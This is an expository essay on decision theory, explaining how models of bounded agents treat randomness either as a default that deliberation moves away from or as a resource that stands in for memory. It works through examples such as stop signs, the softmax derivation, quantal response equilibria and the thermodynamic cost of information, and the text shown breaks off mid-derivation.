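# Randomness in models of bounded agents: a default that thinking overrides, or a resource that stands in for memory

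## Why a fully rational agent has no need to randomise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when their results depend on facts the agent does not know. Its standard form assumes that the agent has unlimited memory and computing power. A bounded agent has limited memory, time or computing power, which can rule out some behaviours or make them harder to carry out. Every person, animal and computer program is a bounded agent, and much of what they do looks random. People vary their choices for no visible reason. Engineers also build randomness into programs deliberately. For example, the champion Go program AlphaZero chooses partly at random which moves to explore.

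Models of bounded agents explain random behaviour in two ways. In some, an agent acts at random until it spends effort on choosing well. In others, an otherwise deterministic agent uses chance to do what its memory does not allow. The philosopher Icard calls these "randomness as default" and "randomness as resource" in the book-length draft *Resource Rationality* (2023), though economists, statisticians, physicists and computer scientists had built most of the models long before. Both kinds of model are replies to an old argument that a rational agent never gains by randomising.

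### A single choice

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A driver approaches a stop sign at an empty crossing. Driving straight through would save time and petrol, but there is a small chance that a police officer is watching. Should the driver ever toss a coin to decide whether to stop?

Suppose the chance of an officer is 0.1, a ticket costs the driver 20 units of utility, and a stop costs 1.1. Then skipping the sign has an expected utility of −2 and stopping has one of −1.1. A fair coin gives the average of the two, −1.55. If the driver skips with probability q, the expected utility is

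−2q − 1.1(1 − q) = −1.1 − 0.9q,

which is a straight line in q, and it is highest at q = 0. The driver should stop, and every bit of probability that goes to skipping makes things worse.

The same holds for any number of actions. If the agent takes each action a with probability π(a), and that action has expected utility EU(a), then the random choice has expected utility Σ π(a) EU(a). This is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If two actions tie for the largest, any mixture of them is as good as either. The agent may then toss a coin, but it would do just as well by picking either action.

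There is a slightly more general way to put this, and it will matter later. A value function V is convex if a mixture is never worth more than the average of its ingredients:

V(Σ pᵢπᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢV(πᵢ).

If an agent's value function V is convex, the best option in a mixture is always at least as good as the mixture itself. Expected utility is the borderline case, in which the mixture's value equals the weighted average of its options' values. So an agent can strictly gain by randomising only if its value function is not convex.

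The argument assumes that a stop is worth the same whether the driver or a coin toss determines it, that the officer's whereabouts don't depend on how the driver decides, and that the driver has a probability for the officer being there. An agent without such a probability might use another criterion, such as expected regret, where regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have had if it had known the facts. Stopping brings a regret of 1.1 if there is no officer, and skipping brings a regret of 18.9 if there is one. The driver minimises the larger of the two expected regrets, at about 1.04, by skipping with probability 0.055. By this measure the mixture is slightly better than always stopping, but it has no advantage once the driver assigns a probability to the officer being there and goes by expected utility.

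### A sequence of choices

Most agents make many choices, and randomising once at the start is not obviously equivalent to randomising along the way. An agent can randomly draw one complete deterministic plan before it begins, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, or make a new random draw at each decision, which they call a behavioural strategy.

A driver has two stop signs ahead and will remember at the second what she did at the first. Her behavioural strategy is to skip the first sign with probability 0.1. If she stopped at the first, she skips the second with probability 0.1, and if she skipped the first, she always stops at the second. She therefore stops at both signs with probability 0.81, skips only the second with probability 0.09, and skips only the first with probability 0.10.

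Now suppose she does all her randomising before she leaves the house. A complete plan specifies whether she stops or skips at the first sign, at the second sign after a stop, and at the second sign after a skip, so there are eight possible plans. She sets each plan's probability by multiplying the probabilities that her behavioural strategy gives to its three choices, which leaves four plans with a probability above zero.

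| First sign | Second sign, after a stop | Second sign, after a skip | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | stop | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 |
| stop | skip | stop | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 |
| skip | stop | stop | 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 |
| skip | skip | stop | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 |

In both of the last two plans she skips and then stops, and together they have probability 0.10. The single draw at home therefore reproduces the behavioural strategy exactly. Icard proves that this method works for any finite number of steps, observations and actions, and adds that a computer can carry out the resulting mixture if it could carry out the original strategy.

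Once all the randomising happens at the start, the driver makes a single choice among plans, and the weighted-average argument applies again. If each stop is worth −1.1 and each skip has an expected value of −2, then stopping twice is worth −2.2 and skipping once is worth −3.1. The driver's random strategy is worth 0.81 × (−2.2) + 0.19 × (−3.1), or about −2.37, so she would do better to stop at both signs.

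The equivalence between mixed and behavioural strategies is known as Kuhn's theorem, after the mathematician Harold Kuhn. Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) states the half that game theorists mostly use: if a player has perfect recall, meaning that she never forgets what she once knew or did, then every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) also states the converse, that every mixed strategy has such a match only if the player has perfect recall. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. A mixed strategy can make her play left-left half the time and right-right half the time, but no behavioural strategy can, because it draws her second choice independently of her first.

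The case against randomising uses the opposite direction of the theorem, which converts behavioural strategies into mixed ones. In Icard's proof, the probabilities in a strategy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, so the agent always knows where it is in the sequence. The theorem therefore does not cover a driver who cannot tell the first stop sign from the second.

The equivalence between a randomising machine and a mixture of deterministic machines also depends on finiteness. Suppose a machine, given any number n, returns each string of n binary digits with equal probability, 2⁻ⁿ. No mixture of deterministic machines can do this, because it must give at least one of them a fixed positive probability. For a large enough n, that probability exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, so the string this machine returns comes up too often. Icard credits the observation to Nimrod Megiddo. It doesn't show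 that anyone would want such a machine.

### What more thinking would buy

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on the foundations of probability, drew a very broad conclusion from considerations like these. In *Probability Theory* (2003) he held that every randomised method has a deterministic alternative that gets "better results from the same data" but requires more thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes a close variant of this remark in his essay *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. When a randomised algorithm beats a deterministic one, he suspects that the deterministic one does something stupid, and he looks for where.

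Jaynes's claim is a little too strong as stated. The weighted-average argument shows that some deterministic plan does at least as well as the random one, so the two may tie. The clause about thinking also matters more than it seems to, because the argument so far leaves out the effort that thinking takes.

Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, was more cautious. In that theory, an agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure of and maximises expected utility. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (1999) opens with two of his remarks. In 1961 he wrote that a naive use of the theory leads quickly to the conclusion that randomisation has no value for statistics, and that this conclusion "is not right". A year later he guessed that the need for it "presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people", and perhaps also in the fact that an investigation usually concerns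 more than one person. He does not say which imperfection he means or how randomisation makes up for it.

Computer scientists have looked for a benefit of randomness in running time, and mostly have not found one. A problem counts as feasible if some program solves it within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. For decades many hoped that some problems would be feasible only for programs that toss coins and accept a small chance of error. Most researchers, Icard reports, now believe that there are no such problems, and they expect the same answer for programs whose memory may grow only as the logarithm of the length of the input. Nobody has proved either belief. Even a proof would give a coarser result than Jaynes's claim, because a deterministic program that takes the square of the randomised program's time still counts as feasible, and an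 agent in a hurry could have good reason to prefer the randomised one. This analysis also does not cover an agent whose memory stays the same size however much data comes in.

Savage's second suggestion, about other people, leads away from bounded agents. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors will learn your strategy before she moves, you should play all three moves with equal probability, but that is because her move now depends on your choice, which breaks an assumption of the argument. If she can't learn your strategy, the argument applies again, and if you think her even slightly more likely to play rock, paper is better than any mixture. Other people can also be a reason to randomise experiments. Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern, in *In Defense of Randomization*, model a decision-maker who relies on a researcher to pick a patient, where the researcher prefers patients who are easy to reach.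 The decision-maker's expected utility is 0.175 if the researcher may choose, and 0.25 if the choice is random or the decision-maker names a patient himself. The gain comes from not letting the researcher choose, and would remain if everyone involved had perfect memory and endless time. R. A. Fisher's older case for randomised experiments is about interpreting evidence, by comparing the data with data that other random assignments might have produced. These may be good reasons to randomise, but they have nothing to do with the agent's limits, so this report does not discuss them further.

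### Utility minus cost

To let those limits in, Icard writes the value of a strategy π as its expected utility minus the cost of the resources that it takes to carry out:

V(π) = U(π) − C(π).

The argument against randomising was about U, which is still linear, so whether V is convex now depends on C. If the cost of a random strategy is always the average cost of the deterministic plans it mixes, the argument still holds. But suppose that a random strategy π* behaves exactly like a mixture of the plans πᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and that its cost is lower than their average, so that C(π*) < Σ pᵢC(πᵢ). Its utility equals the plans' average utility, so its value is above their average value, and V is not convex.

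This allows for randomness but does not show that an agent should randomise, because a random strategy can beat the average of some plans without beating the best of them. Suppose two plans are worth 10 and 0 after costs, and a random strategy mimics an even mixture of them while saving one unit of cost. The random strategy is worth 6, which is above the average of 5, but the agent should still take the plan worth 10. A model must assume more about cost to imply that an agent ought to act at random, and it can do so in two quite different ways.

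One is that certainty itself is expensive. Go back to the single stop sign, and suppose that without any thought the driver would be as likely to stop as to skip. Let s be the probability of stopping, and suppose, purely for illustration, that it costs 2(s − ½)² to move s away from one half. Then

V(s) = −2 + 0.9s − 2(s − ½)².

If the driver does no thinking, s stays at one half and the value is −1.55. If the driver thinks until stopping is certain, the value falls to −1.6. The best choice is s = 0.725, with a value of about −1.45. Each equal step from even odds towards certainty brings the same gain, but the penalty for thinking is almost zero for the first small step and much larger for the last ones. In such a model V is concave in the probabilities, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so its maximum can lie at a mixture.

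The quadratic cost is a toy. The cost that most of these models use comes from information theory, and it takes two definitions. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and it measures, in bits, how unpredictable a draw from p is. It is also, roughly, the average number of binary digits per draw in the most economical code. With eight equally likely actions the entropy is 3 bits, since each action needs a label of three digits. Now suppose that one of the eight has probability 1/2, two have 1/8 each, three have 1/16 each and two have 1/32 each. A good code gives the common action a label of one digit and the rare ones up to five, and the average comes to about 2.3.

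Relative entropy measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

In terms of codes, relative entropy is the number of digits you waste per draw if you use a code made for q on draws from p. Icard calculates it for the two distributions above. With p as the uneven one and q as the even one, the waste is 3 − 2.3, or about 0.7 bits. With the two swapped, it is about 0.6 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because its value depends on which distribution the agent starts from.

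To turn relative entropy, D, into a cost of deliberation, let q be the default distribution, the probabilities with which the agent would act without thinking about the choice, and let p be the distribution it settles on. If the default makes eight actions equally likely, D is 3 bits when the agent becomes certain of one action and 0.7 bits when it settles on the uneven distribution. If the cost is proportional to D, V is again concave, and the best choice follows the softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable but gives every action possible under the default a nonzero probability. Icard calls the idea bold, which seems fair, because it is a theorem that D counts wasted digits but only a hypothesis that it also measures the effort of making a decision.

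A model can also rule out some plans entirely. In the toy example the driver could have become certain but chose not to. An agent with too little memory may not have that option at all. Such an agent is usually modelled as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state comes with an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and what the machine has just observed. The automaton is randomised if its actions or its moves between states can be random.

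A machine with two states can alternate between left and right by going left in one state, right in the other, and switching states after every move. Its two states give it one bit of memory, enough to track which move comes next. A deterministic machine with one state cannot alternate, because it must go left every time or right every time. If the task is to go left exactly twice in four moves, the two-state machine always succeeds. Both deterministic one-state machines always fail, so choosing between them at random beforehand does not help. But a one-state machine that tosses a fair coin at every move succeeds with probability 6/16.

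The weighted-average argument still holds for the machines that fit into memory, because U is linear over them and no mixture of them beats the best. But the equivalence that the argument relied on for sequences no longer holds. Kuhn's recipe would replace the coin-tossing machine with an even draw from all sixteen sequences of four moves, and a deterministic machine with one state can carry out only two of them. In terms of V = U − C, C is zero for whatever fits into memory and infinite for everything else.

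These two departures from the argument separate Icard's two views. On the default view, the agent starts from what Brian Skyrms called a state of indecision. V is concave because leaving that state takes effort, and the agent's choice keeps whatever randomness remains when it stops thinking. On the resource view, the agent may well be deterministic by default, doing the same mediocre thing every time, and chance gives it behaviours that its memory would otherwise rule out.

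We can distinguish the two roles of randomness by asking what would happen if thinking took no effort. The driver in the toy example would always stop at the sign. The one-state machine would gain nothing, because it has nothing left to work out. Icard stresses that a bounded memory can make randomising worthwhile even for an agent that finds its best course of action without effort. Without its coin, the machine's success rate would fall from 6 in 16 to zero.

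## Randomness as the default: choice as a costly move away from chance

On the default view, an agent needs effort to shift its choices from a default distribution towards better actions. Philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have each built models of this kind, which differ in the starting probabilities and in what the agent's effort is used for.

The philosopher Skyrms set out his version in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His agent starts in a state of indecision, in which each action has a probability. It works out the actions' expected utilities, shifts probability towards the better ones, and repeats. Deliberating can turn up relevant information, which the agent feeds back to recalculate, "processing costs permitting", as Skyrms puts it in a passage that Pacuit quotes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*.

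An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics*, runs one of Skyrms's rules. At each step it compares each action's expected utility with the average utility under the agent's current probabilities of choosing each action. If an action's utility is above the average, the rule adds the difference to that action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and each starts with a probability of one third. The average is 0.5, so only the best action gains. Its probability rises to 5/9 after one step, 2/3 after two and 11/15 after three, and it approaches 1 if the agent keeps deliberating. An agent that has to act after two steps still has a one in three chance of choosing a worse action.

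Some deliberation ends in indecision even when thinking takes no time or effort. In a well-known puzzle, a traveller can go to Aleppo or to Damascus, and believes that Death has predicted the choice and is waiting in the chosen city. The more the traveller leans towards Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, so the probability of choosing each city settles somewhere between 0 and 1. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that indecision is the right attitude in some of the cases where Skyrms's procedure ends this way. This indecision comes from the structure of the problem, so a faster or more patient agent would have it too.

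Schwarz also questions what a state of indecision is. Skyrms sometimes writes as if it were only the agent's beliefs about what it will do, but believing that you will probably go to Aleppo does not make it probable that you will. The default view needs a stronger link between the state and action. *Dynamic Deliberation*, a paper on Skyrms's model, provides one by treating the state as a best estimate of how the agent would act if it had to choose immediately.

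In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000; revised version published 2002), the economists Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull model a decision-maker who wants a particular outcome but must make an effort to avoid mistakes in bringing it about. The model subtracts the disutility of this effort from the utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, focus more on the effort of finding the best action. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared all its escape routes. They treat a decision as a change in the probabilities with which the agent would otherwise have acted, and this change takes effort.

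A chess player spends effort looking for a good move, while a surgeon may know exactly where to cut and spend effort keeping a steady hand. The same mathematics can describe both, because the modeled effort depends only on the probabilities at the start and at the end.

### Deriving the softmax rule

Let δ(a) be the default probability of action a, and π(a) its probability after deliberation. If the agent pays 1/β for each unit of relative entropy between the two distributions, the value of ending up with π is

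V(π) = Σ π(a) EU(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/δ(a)].

We now use the natural logarithm, so relative entropy is in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and changing units only rescales β. Using relative entropy as the cost needs a separate argument, but once we assume it, we can derive the rest with calculus.

We want the π that makes V as large as possible, given that the probabilities must sum to one. The standard method is to add a term for this constraint, with an unknown multiplier λ:

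L = V(π) + λ(1 − Σ π(a)).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each π(a) is zero. The only part that needs care is π(a) ln[π(a)/δ(a)], which is a product. Its derivative is ln[π(a)/δ(a)] + 1, where the 1 comes from differentiating the logarithm. (The appendix to Icard's draft has the 1 inside the logarithm, which is a misprint, though the final formula there is right.) So for every action,

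EU(a) − (1/β)(ln[π(a)/δ(a)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

ln[π(a)/δ(a)] = β EU(a) − (1 + βλ),

and therefore

π(a) = δ(a) e^(β EU(a)) · e^(−(1 + βλ)).

The last factor is the same for every action, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. Let Z = Σ δ(a) e^(β EU(a)), the sum over all the actions. Then the last factor must be 1/Z, and

π\*(a) = δ(a) e^(β EU(a)) / Z.

This is the softmax rule. A zero derivative does not by itself guarantee a maximum, but we can check this directly. Solve the rule for EU(a), put the result back into V, and everything collapses to

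V(π) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) D(π ‖ π\*).

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π\* is the unique best choice, with value (1/β) ln Z, and any other π falls short of that value by its relative entropy from π\*, divided by β.

### Three actions

With β = 2 and a uniform default, the same three actions, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, have weights e^(β EU(a)) of e², e and 1, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

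The relative entropy of this distribution from the default is about 0.27 nats, which reduces the agent's utility by 0.133. Its expected utility is 0.788, so about 0.65 is left. Without thinking, the agent would get 0.5. Choosing the best action with certainty gives an expected utility of 1, but it requires ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which reduces utility by 0.55 and leaves 0.45. This agent would therefore do better to act without thinking than to insist on certainty.

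Now suppose that the agent has a bad habit, and its default probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with the worst action the most likely. With the same β, it ends up with about 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229. It has moved further from its default than the other agent did, by 0.37 nats, but it still takes the worst action more often than the middle one. The reason is easiest to see in the odds between two actions:

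π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [δ(a)/δ(b)] · e^(β(EU(a) − EU(b))).

By default the worst action is three times as likely as the middle one. Deliberation multiplies the odds in favour of the middle action by e, or about 2.7, so the worst action is still slightly more likely. If β were above 2.2, the middle action would be more likely.

| β | Uniform default | Default of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.600 |
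| 0.5 | 0.419, 0.326, 0.254 | 0.278, 0.216, 0.506 |
| 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.564, 0.207, 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.918, 0.075, 0.006 | 0.907, 0.074, 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.993, 0.007, below 0.001 | 0.993, 0.007, below 0.001 |

As β goes to zero, every factor e^(β EU(a)) goes to 1 and the agent follows its default. As β goes to infinity, the weight of the best action outgrows all the others, so its probability goes to 1 and the default stops mattering, with two exceptions. If several actions tie for best, the agent divides its probability among them in proportion to their default probabilities. And if an action has a default probability of zero, its probability stays at zero however large β is, so more thinking can't lead the agent to choose it.

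At every finite β the best choice is random, provided that the default allows more than one action and does not confine the agent to equally certain habits. This follows from the formula, which multiplies positive numbers. In the example with a uniform default, if the agent is certain to take the best action, moving one percentage point of probability to the middle action lowers expected utility by 0.005 but lowers the cost by 0.028. The cost rises so steeply near certainty that the agent always gains by leaving at least a little probability on other actions.

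This result depends on the cost function. In the quadratic example of the driver at the stop sign, the marginal cost of the last step was finite, and the driver would have become certain if thinking had been slightly less than half as costly. With relative entropy, the marginal cost of reducing an action's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The result can matter little in practice, though. At β = 100, the middle action has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so nobody could tell the agent from a deterministic one.

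A uniform default is also less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how we list the actions. Suppose the worthless action comes in two versions, such as pressing a dead button with the left hand or with the right. If we count four actions and give each a default probability of one quarter, the probability of choosing the best action falls from 0.665 to 0.610. If the two versions instead split the original third, it stays at 0.665. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of the second result, in which dividing the options more finely does not make the decision harder.

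### How an agent could follow the rule

An obvious objection is that an agent that maximises V must solve the original problem with a cost added, so it seems to need more computing power than an agent without limits. If we then add a cost for solving this larger problem, we get a still larger one, and so on forever.

Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent tries to find the best action, not to maximise V, and something interrupts it before it finishes. An outside observer can then describe its choices as a trade-off between utility and cost, although the agent never weighed the two.

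Ortega and Braun illustrate this with an urn of numbered balls. The agent draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and keeps track of the highest number so far. It follows a fixed rule, but its final choice is random because the draws are. Additional draws help less and less. In one example, the balls are numbered from 1 to 10, with most in the middle of the range, and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02. The agent does best to stop after about 35 draws.

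They let the number of draws play the role of β, and prove that the gap between keeping the best of many draws and following the softmax rule shrinks exponentially as the number grows. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with many draws both procedures choose the best option almost every time, and any two procedures that do so must nearly agree. With few draws they can differ. If the agent keeps the better of two draws from our three actions, it takes the best, middle and worst with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Matching the odds between the best and middle actions requires a β of about 1.0, but matching the odds between the middle and worst requires about 2.2.

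A different kind of search follows the softmax rule exactly. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, the agent draws an action from its default distribution and accepts it with probability e^(β(EU(a) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 2, the agent in our example accepts the best action every time, the middle one 37% of the time, and the worst one 14% of the time. An action's chance of being the final choice is proportional to its default probability times its chance of acceptance, which is the softmax rule.

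Under the uniform default this takes two draws on average, and under the bad habit it takes 2.8. At β = 0 the agent accepts the first draw. As β grows it rejects more draws, and the average rises towards three under the uniform default and five under the bad habit.

The advantage is greater when there are many options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies with utilities between 0 and 1, and the number the agent inspected before accepting one grew roughly in proportion to β. This number did not depend on how many policies there were, as long as good ones were equally common. An agent that insisted on the best would have had to check all million. However, the searching agent needs to know U\*, or at least a number that no option exceeds, before it begins. If the number is too high, the agent still follows the rule but wastes draws. If the number is too low, the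 agent accepts several good options equally readily and no longer follows the rule.

### Players who start out random

In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others do, so a player who expects others to act at random may act differently even if she makes no mistakes herself. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best replies with noisy ones. Each player chooses better strategies more often than worse ones and assumes the others do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player correctly expects the probabilities with which the others play their strategies.

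The most common version uses the softmax rule, and Ortega and Braun point out that it is the special case of their model in which every default is uniform. Consider two hunters who must each choose between a stag and a hare. A hunter who goes after the hare gets 3, whatever the other does. The stag is worth 4 to each if they both hunt it, and nothing to a hunter who tries it alone. If each hunts the stag with probability p, then going for the stag is worth 4p on average, and the equilibrium condition is

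p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(3 − 4p))).

This gives p = 0.5 at β = 0, 0.28 at β = 0.5, and 0.06 at β = 1. As β rises further, the hunters become certain to hunt hares, although they would both be better off if they both hunted the stag. This happens because they start from random choice. Against a partner who chooses at random, the stag is worth only 2, so any reasoning pushes both hunters towards the hare, which makes the stag even less attractive.

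In another Nash equilibrium, both hunt the stag, and for large β there are quantal response equilibria close to it. But a path that starts from random play and follows the equilibrium as β increases does not reach them. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games such a path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. A different default can lead to another one. If both hunters start with a probability of 0.8 for the stag, the stag is worth 3.2 at the outset, and p rises to 0.86 at β = 1 and then towards 1. The default can therefore determine what the players do even once the randomness is gone, which can't happen in a single-agent choice with one best action.

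Level-k models also begin with random play, but they represent reasoning as discrete steps. In most versions, a level-0 player chooses uniformly at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the hunting game, a level-1 hunter expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so she hunts the hare, and so do hunters at every higher level.

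The levels are easier to tell apart in a game where many players each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so level-1 players say about 33, level-2 players say about 22, and higher levels approach the Nash equilibrium at zero. The randomness disappears at the first step of reasoning, and later steps only change which number the player names. With quantal response, randomness fades gradually. A level-k model also doesn't need anyone to act at random, because a level-1 player only has to believe that others do.

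More reasoning does not always remove randomness from a game. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann gets 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, while Bob gets 1 if the coins differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann shows heads 50% of the time and Bob 20%. In the quantal response equilibrium at β = 1, Ann shows heads about 72% of the time and Bob about 39%. As β grows, play approaches the Nash equilibrium, which is still random because either player could exploit a predictable opponent. The players' limits account only for the difference between the two sets of percentages.

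Models like these can be hard to refute. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general theory can fit any pattern of play in any game where the players choose once, even under strong restrictions on how their errors are distributed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) therefore place conditions directly on the players' responses in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, such as requiring every strategy to have a positive probability and better strategies to have higher ones. The softmax version with a uniform default meets these conditions and is much easier to refute.

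The same difficulty returns if we let the default vary. For any β and any π that gives every action a positive probability, π is the optimal choice when the default is δ(a) ∝ π(a) e^(−β EU(a)). Suppose that someone takes our three actions equally often. They may have failed to think at all, or, with β = 2, they may have started from default probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 and worked quite hard to overcome a strong preference for the worst action. To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence about the default that does not come from the choices we are trying to explain.

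## Reasons for measuring the cost of deliberation by relative entropy

The softmax rule depends on measuring the cost of deliberation by relative entropy, and other measures lead to other rules. Mattsson and Weibull argue for relative entropy from axioms. Ortega and Braun argue for it from the physics of computation and from the number of options an agent has to examine.

### Axioms for the cost of control

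Mattsson and Weibull start with an unknown function c(π, δ), the cost of moving from the default δ to the distribution π. They assume that it varies continuously with both distributions and is zero only when the agent keeps to its default. As Icard restates them, they then add three axioms:

- **Relabelling:** the cost depends only on the probabilities, and not on which action has which name.
- **Ruling out:** it costs more to rule out more actions. If eight actions are equally likely, narrowing them down to two costs more than narrowing them down to four.
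- **Additivity:** if the agent first decides between two groups of actions and then decides within a group, the costs of the stages add up to the cost of the whole decision. The cost of deciding within a group counts in proportion to the final probability of that group.

Arthur Hobson proved in 1969 that only relative entropy and its constant multiples meet these conditions. *A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) gives a much shorter proof, which we can follow in an example.

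Suppose an agent is equally likely to press a left or a right button, and we want to know the cost x of moving to probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Imagine that each button comes in a red and a blue version, with these default probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Blue | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The agent can reach its goal just by ruling out the blue buttons. Red had a default probability of one half, so we count the cost of this step as one bit. Among the red buttons, left is already three times as likely as right, so the agent has no further decision to make.

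The agent can also do this in the opposite order, first moving from even odds to 3/4 and 1/4 between left and right, which costs x, and then settling on red. To find the cost of settling on red, let L(a) be the cost of becoming certain of something with default probability a. Becoming certain of one of six equally likely options must cost the same as narrowing six to three and then three to one, so L(1/6) = L(1/2) + L(1/3). In general, L(ab) = L(a) + L(b), and the only well-behaved functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Since L(1/2) is one bit, L(a) = log₂(1/a).

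If the agent has chosen left, red has a default probability of 3/4, and the cost of settling on it is 0.42 bits. If the agent has chosen right, red has a default probability of 1/4, and the cost is 2 bits. The average of these costs, weighted by 3/4 and 1/4, is 0.81 bits. The total cost must be one bit by either route, so x is the remaining 0.19 bits, which is the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old one. Leinster's proof applies the same argument to any two distributions.

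This proof depends almost entirely on additivity. The ruling-out axiom only makes the constant positive, and Leinster can weaken continuity considerably. Without additivity, many other costs satisfy the remaining axioms. One is the quadratic cost from the stop-sign example, which ignores labels, is zero at the default, and rises as the driver rules more out. It belongs to a family of costs that obey a rule similar to additivity but with different weights on the stages. Under the quadratic cost, an agent can do best by becoming certain, so the conclusion that a bounded agent always keeps a little randomness depends heavily on additivity.

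Hobson and Cheng (1973), in *A Comparison of the Shannon and Kullback Information Measures*, call such postulates natural, but they are writing about information. If you learn that a fair die has landed on an even number, you gain ln 2 nats. If you then learn that the number isn't two, you gain another ln(3/2). The total is ln 3, the same as if you had learned at once that the number was four or six.

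It is less clear that effort adds up in this way. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Greece, and then a hotel. The axiom weights the effort of choosing an Italian hotel by the probability that you end up in Italy. But a careful planner compares hotels in both countries before choosing a country, so she makes both efforts in full. What she learns about Italian hotels may also make Greek ones easier to judge.

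This objection has less force against Mattsson and Weibull's model, in which the agent already knows what it wants and makes an effort to avoid mistakes. For example, a surgeon guides her hand to the right region and then to the right spot, and she needs to be precise only in the region where her hand is. Additivity is at least a reasonable approximation in her case, but it is harder to defend for a chess player who is still looking for a good move.

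Even if we accept the axiom, it does not cover changes of mind. Hobson and Cheng point out that relative entropy does not add up over every sequence of changes. Suppose an agent has six equally likely options, narrows them down to the even numbers, and then decides that anything except option one will do. The relative entropy of its final distribution from its default is only ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. But the second step alone has infinite relative entropy, because it brings back options that the agent had ruled out. Relative entropy depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, so it can't measure the effort of an agent that wavers. If an agent leans strongly towards one option and then returns to its default, the relative entropy is zero, however hard it thought.

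### Work done on a gas

Any real decision-maker is a physical system, so it must process information by physical means. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), by Ortega and Braun, therefore looks for the cost of decisions in thermodynamics. Their argument uses a thought experiment that Icard takes from the physicist Richard Feynman.

A single atom moves around in a box of volume V₁ at a constant temperature T. A piston slowly compresses the space to a smaller volume V₂. At volume V the average pressure of a one-atom gas is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. To find the work that the piston does, we integrate the pressure over the change in volume:

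W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln(V₁/V₂),

with the integral running from V₂ to V₁. Halving the volume therefore takes work of kT ln 2, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. It also halves the space in which the atom could be, so we gain one bit of information about its position. John von Neumann estimated that this is the least energy that an elementary act of information can take.

To connect the box with choice, Ortega and Braun divide it into cells, one for each action. Before the compression, the atom is in cell a with probability δ(a), which is the cell's share of the whole box. Afterwards it is there with probability π(a), the cell's share of the space that remains. If the compression shrinks cell a from V₁(a) to V₂(a), then

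V₁/V₂ = [V₁(a)/V₂(a)] · [π(a)/δ(a)].

Now take logarithms, average over the cells using the probabilities π(a), and multiply by kT:

W = Σ π(a) W(a) + kT D(π ‖ δ).

Here W(a) = kT ln[V₁(a)/V₂(a)] is the work of compressing cell a on its own. The rest of the work corresponds to the change in our information about which cell the atom is in.

For example, let the box have two equal cells, and let the space that remains be half the box, with 3/8 of the original volume on the left and 1/8 on the right. The total work is 0.693 kT. Compressing the cells separately takes 0.288 kT on the left and 1.386 kT on the right, or 0.562 kT on average. The difference is 0.131 kT, which corresponds to 0.131 nats, or 0.19 bits. This has the same structure as the example of the red and blue buttons, with the remaining space in place of the red buttons. So far, we have a real physical system in which the work required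 obeys the additivity axiom.

The next step takes us from the gas to the agent. Ortega and Braun replace W(a), the work of compressing a cell, with −U(a), the disutility of an action. If we also reverse the sign of the whole expression, it becomes

Σ π(a) U(a) − kT D(π ‖ δ),

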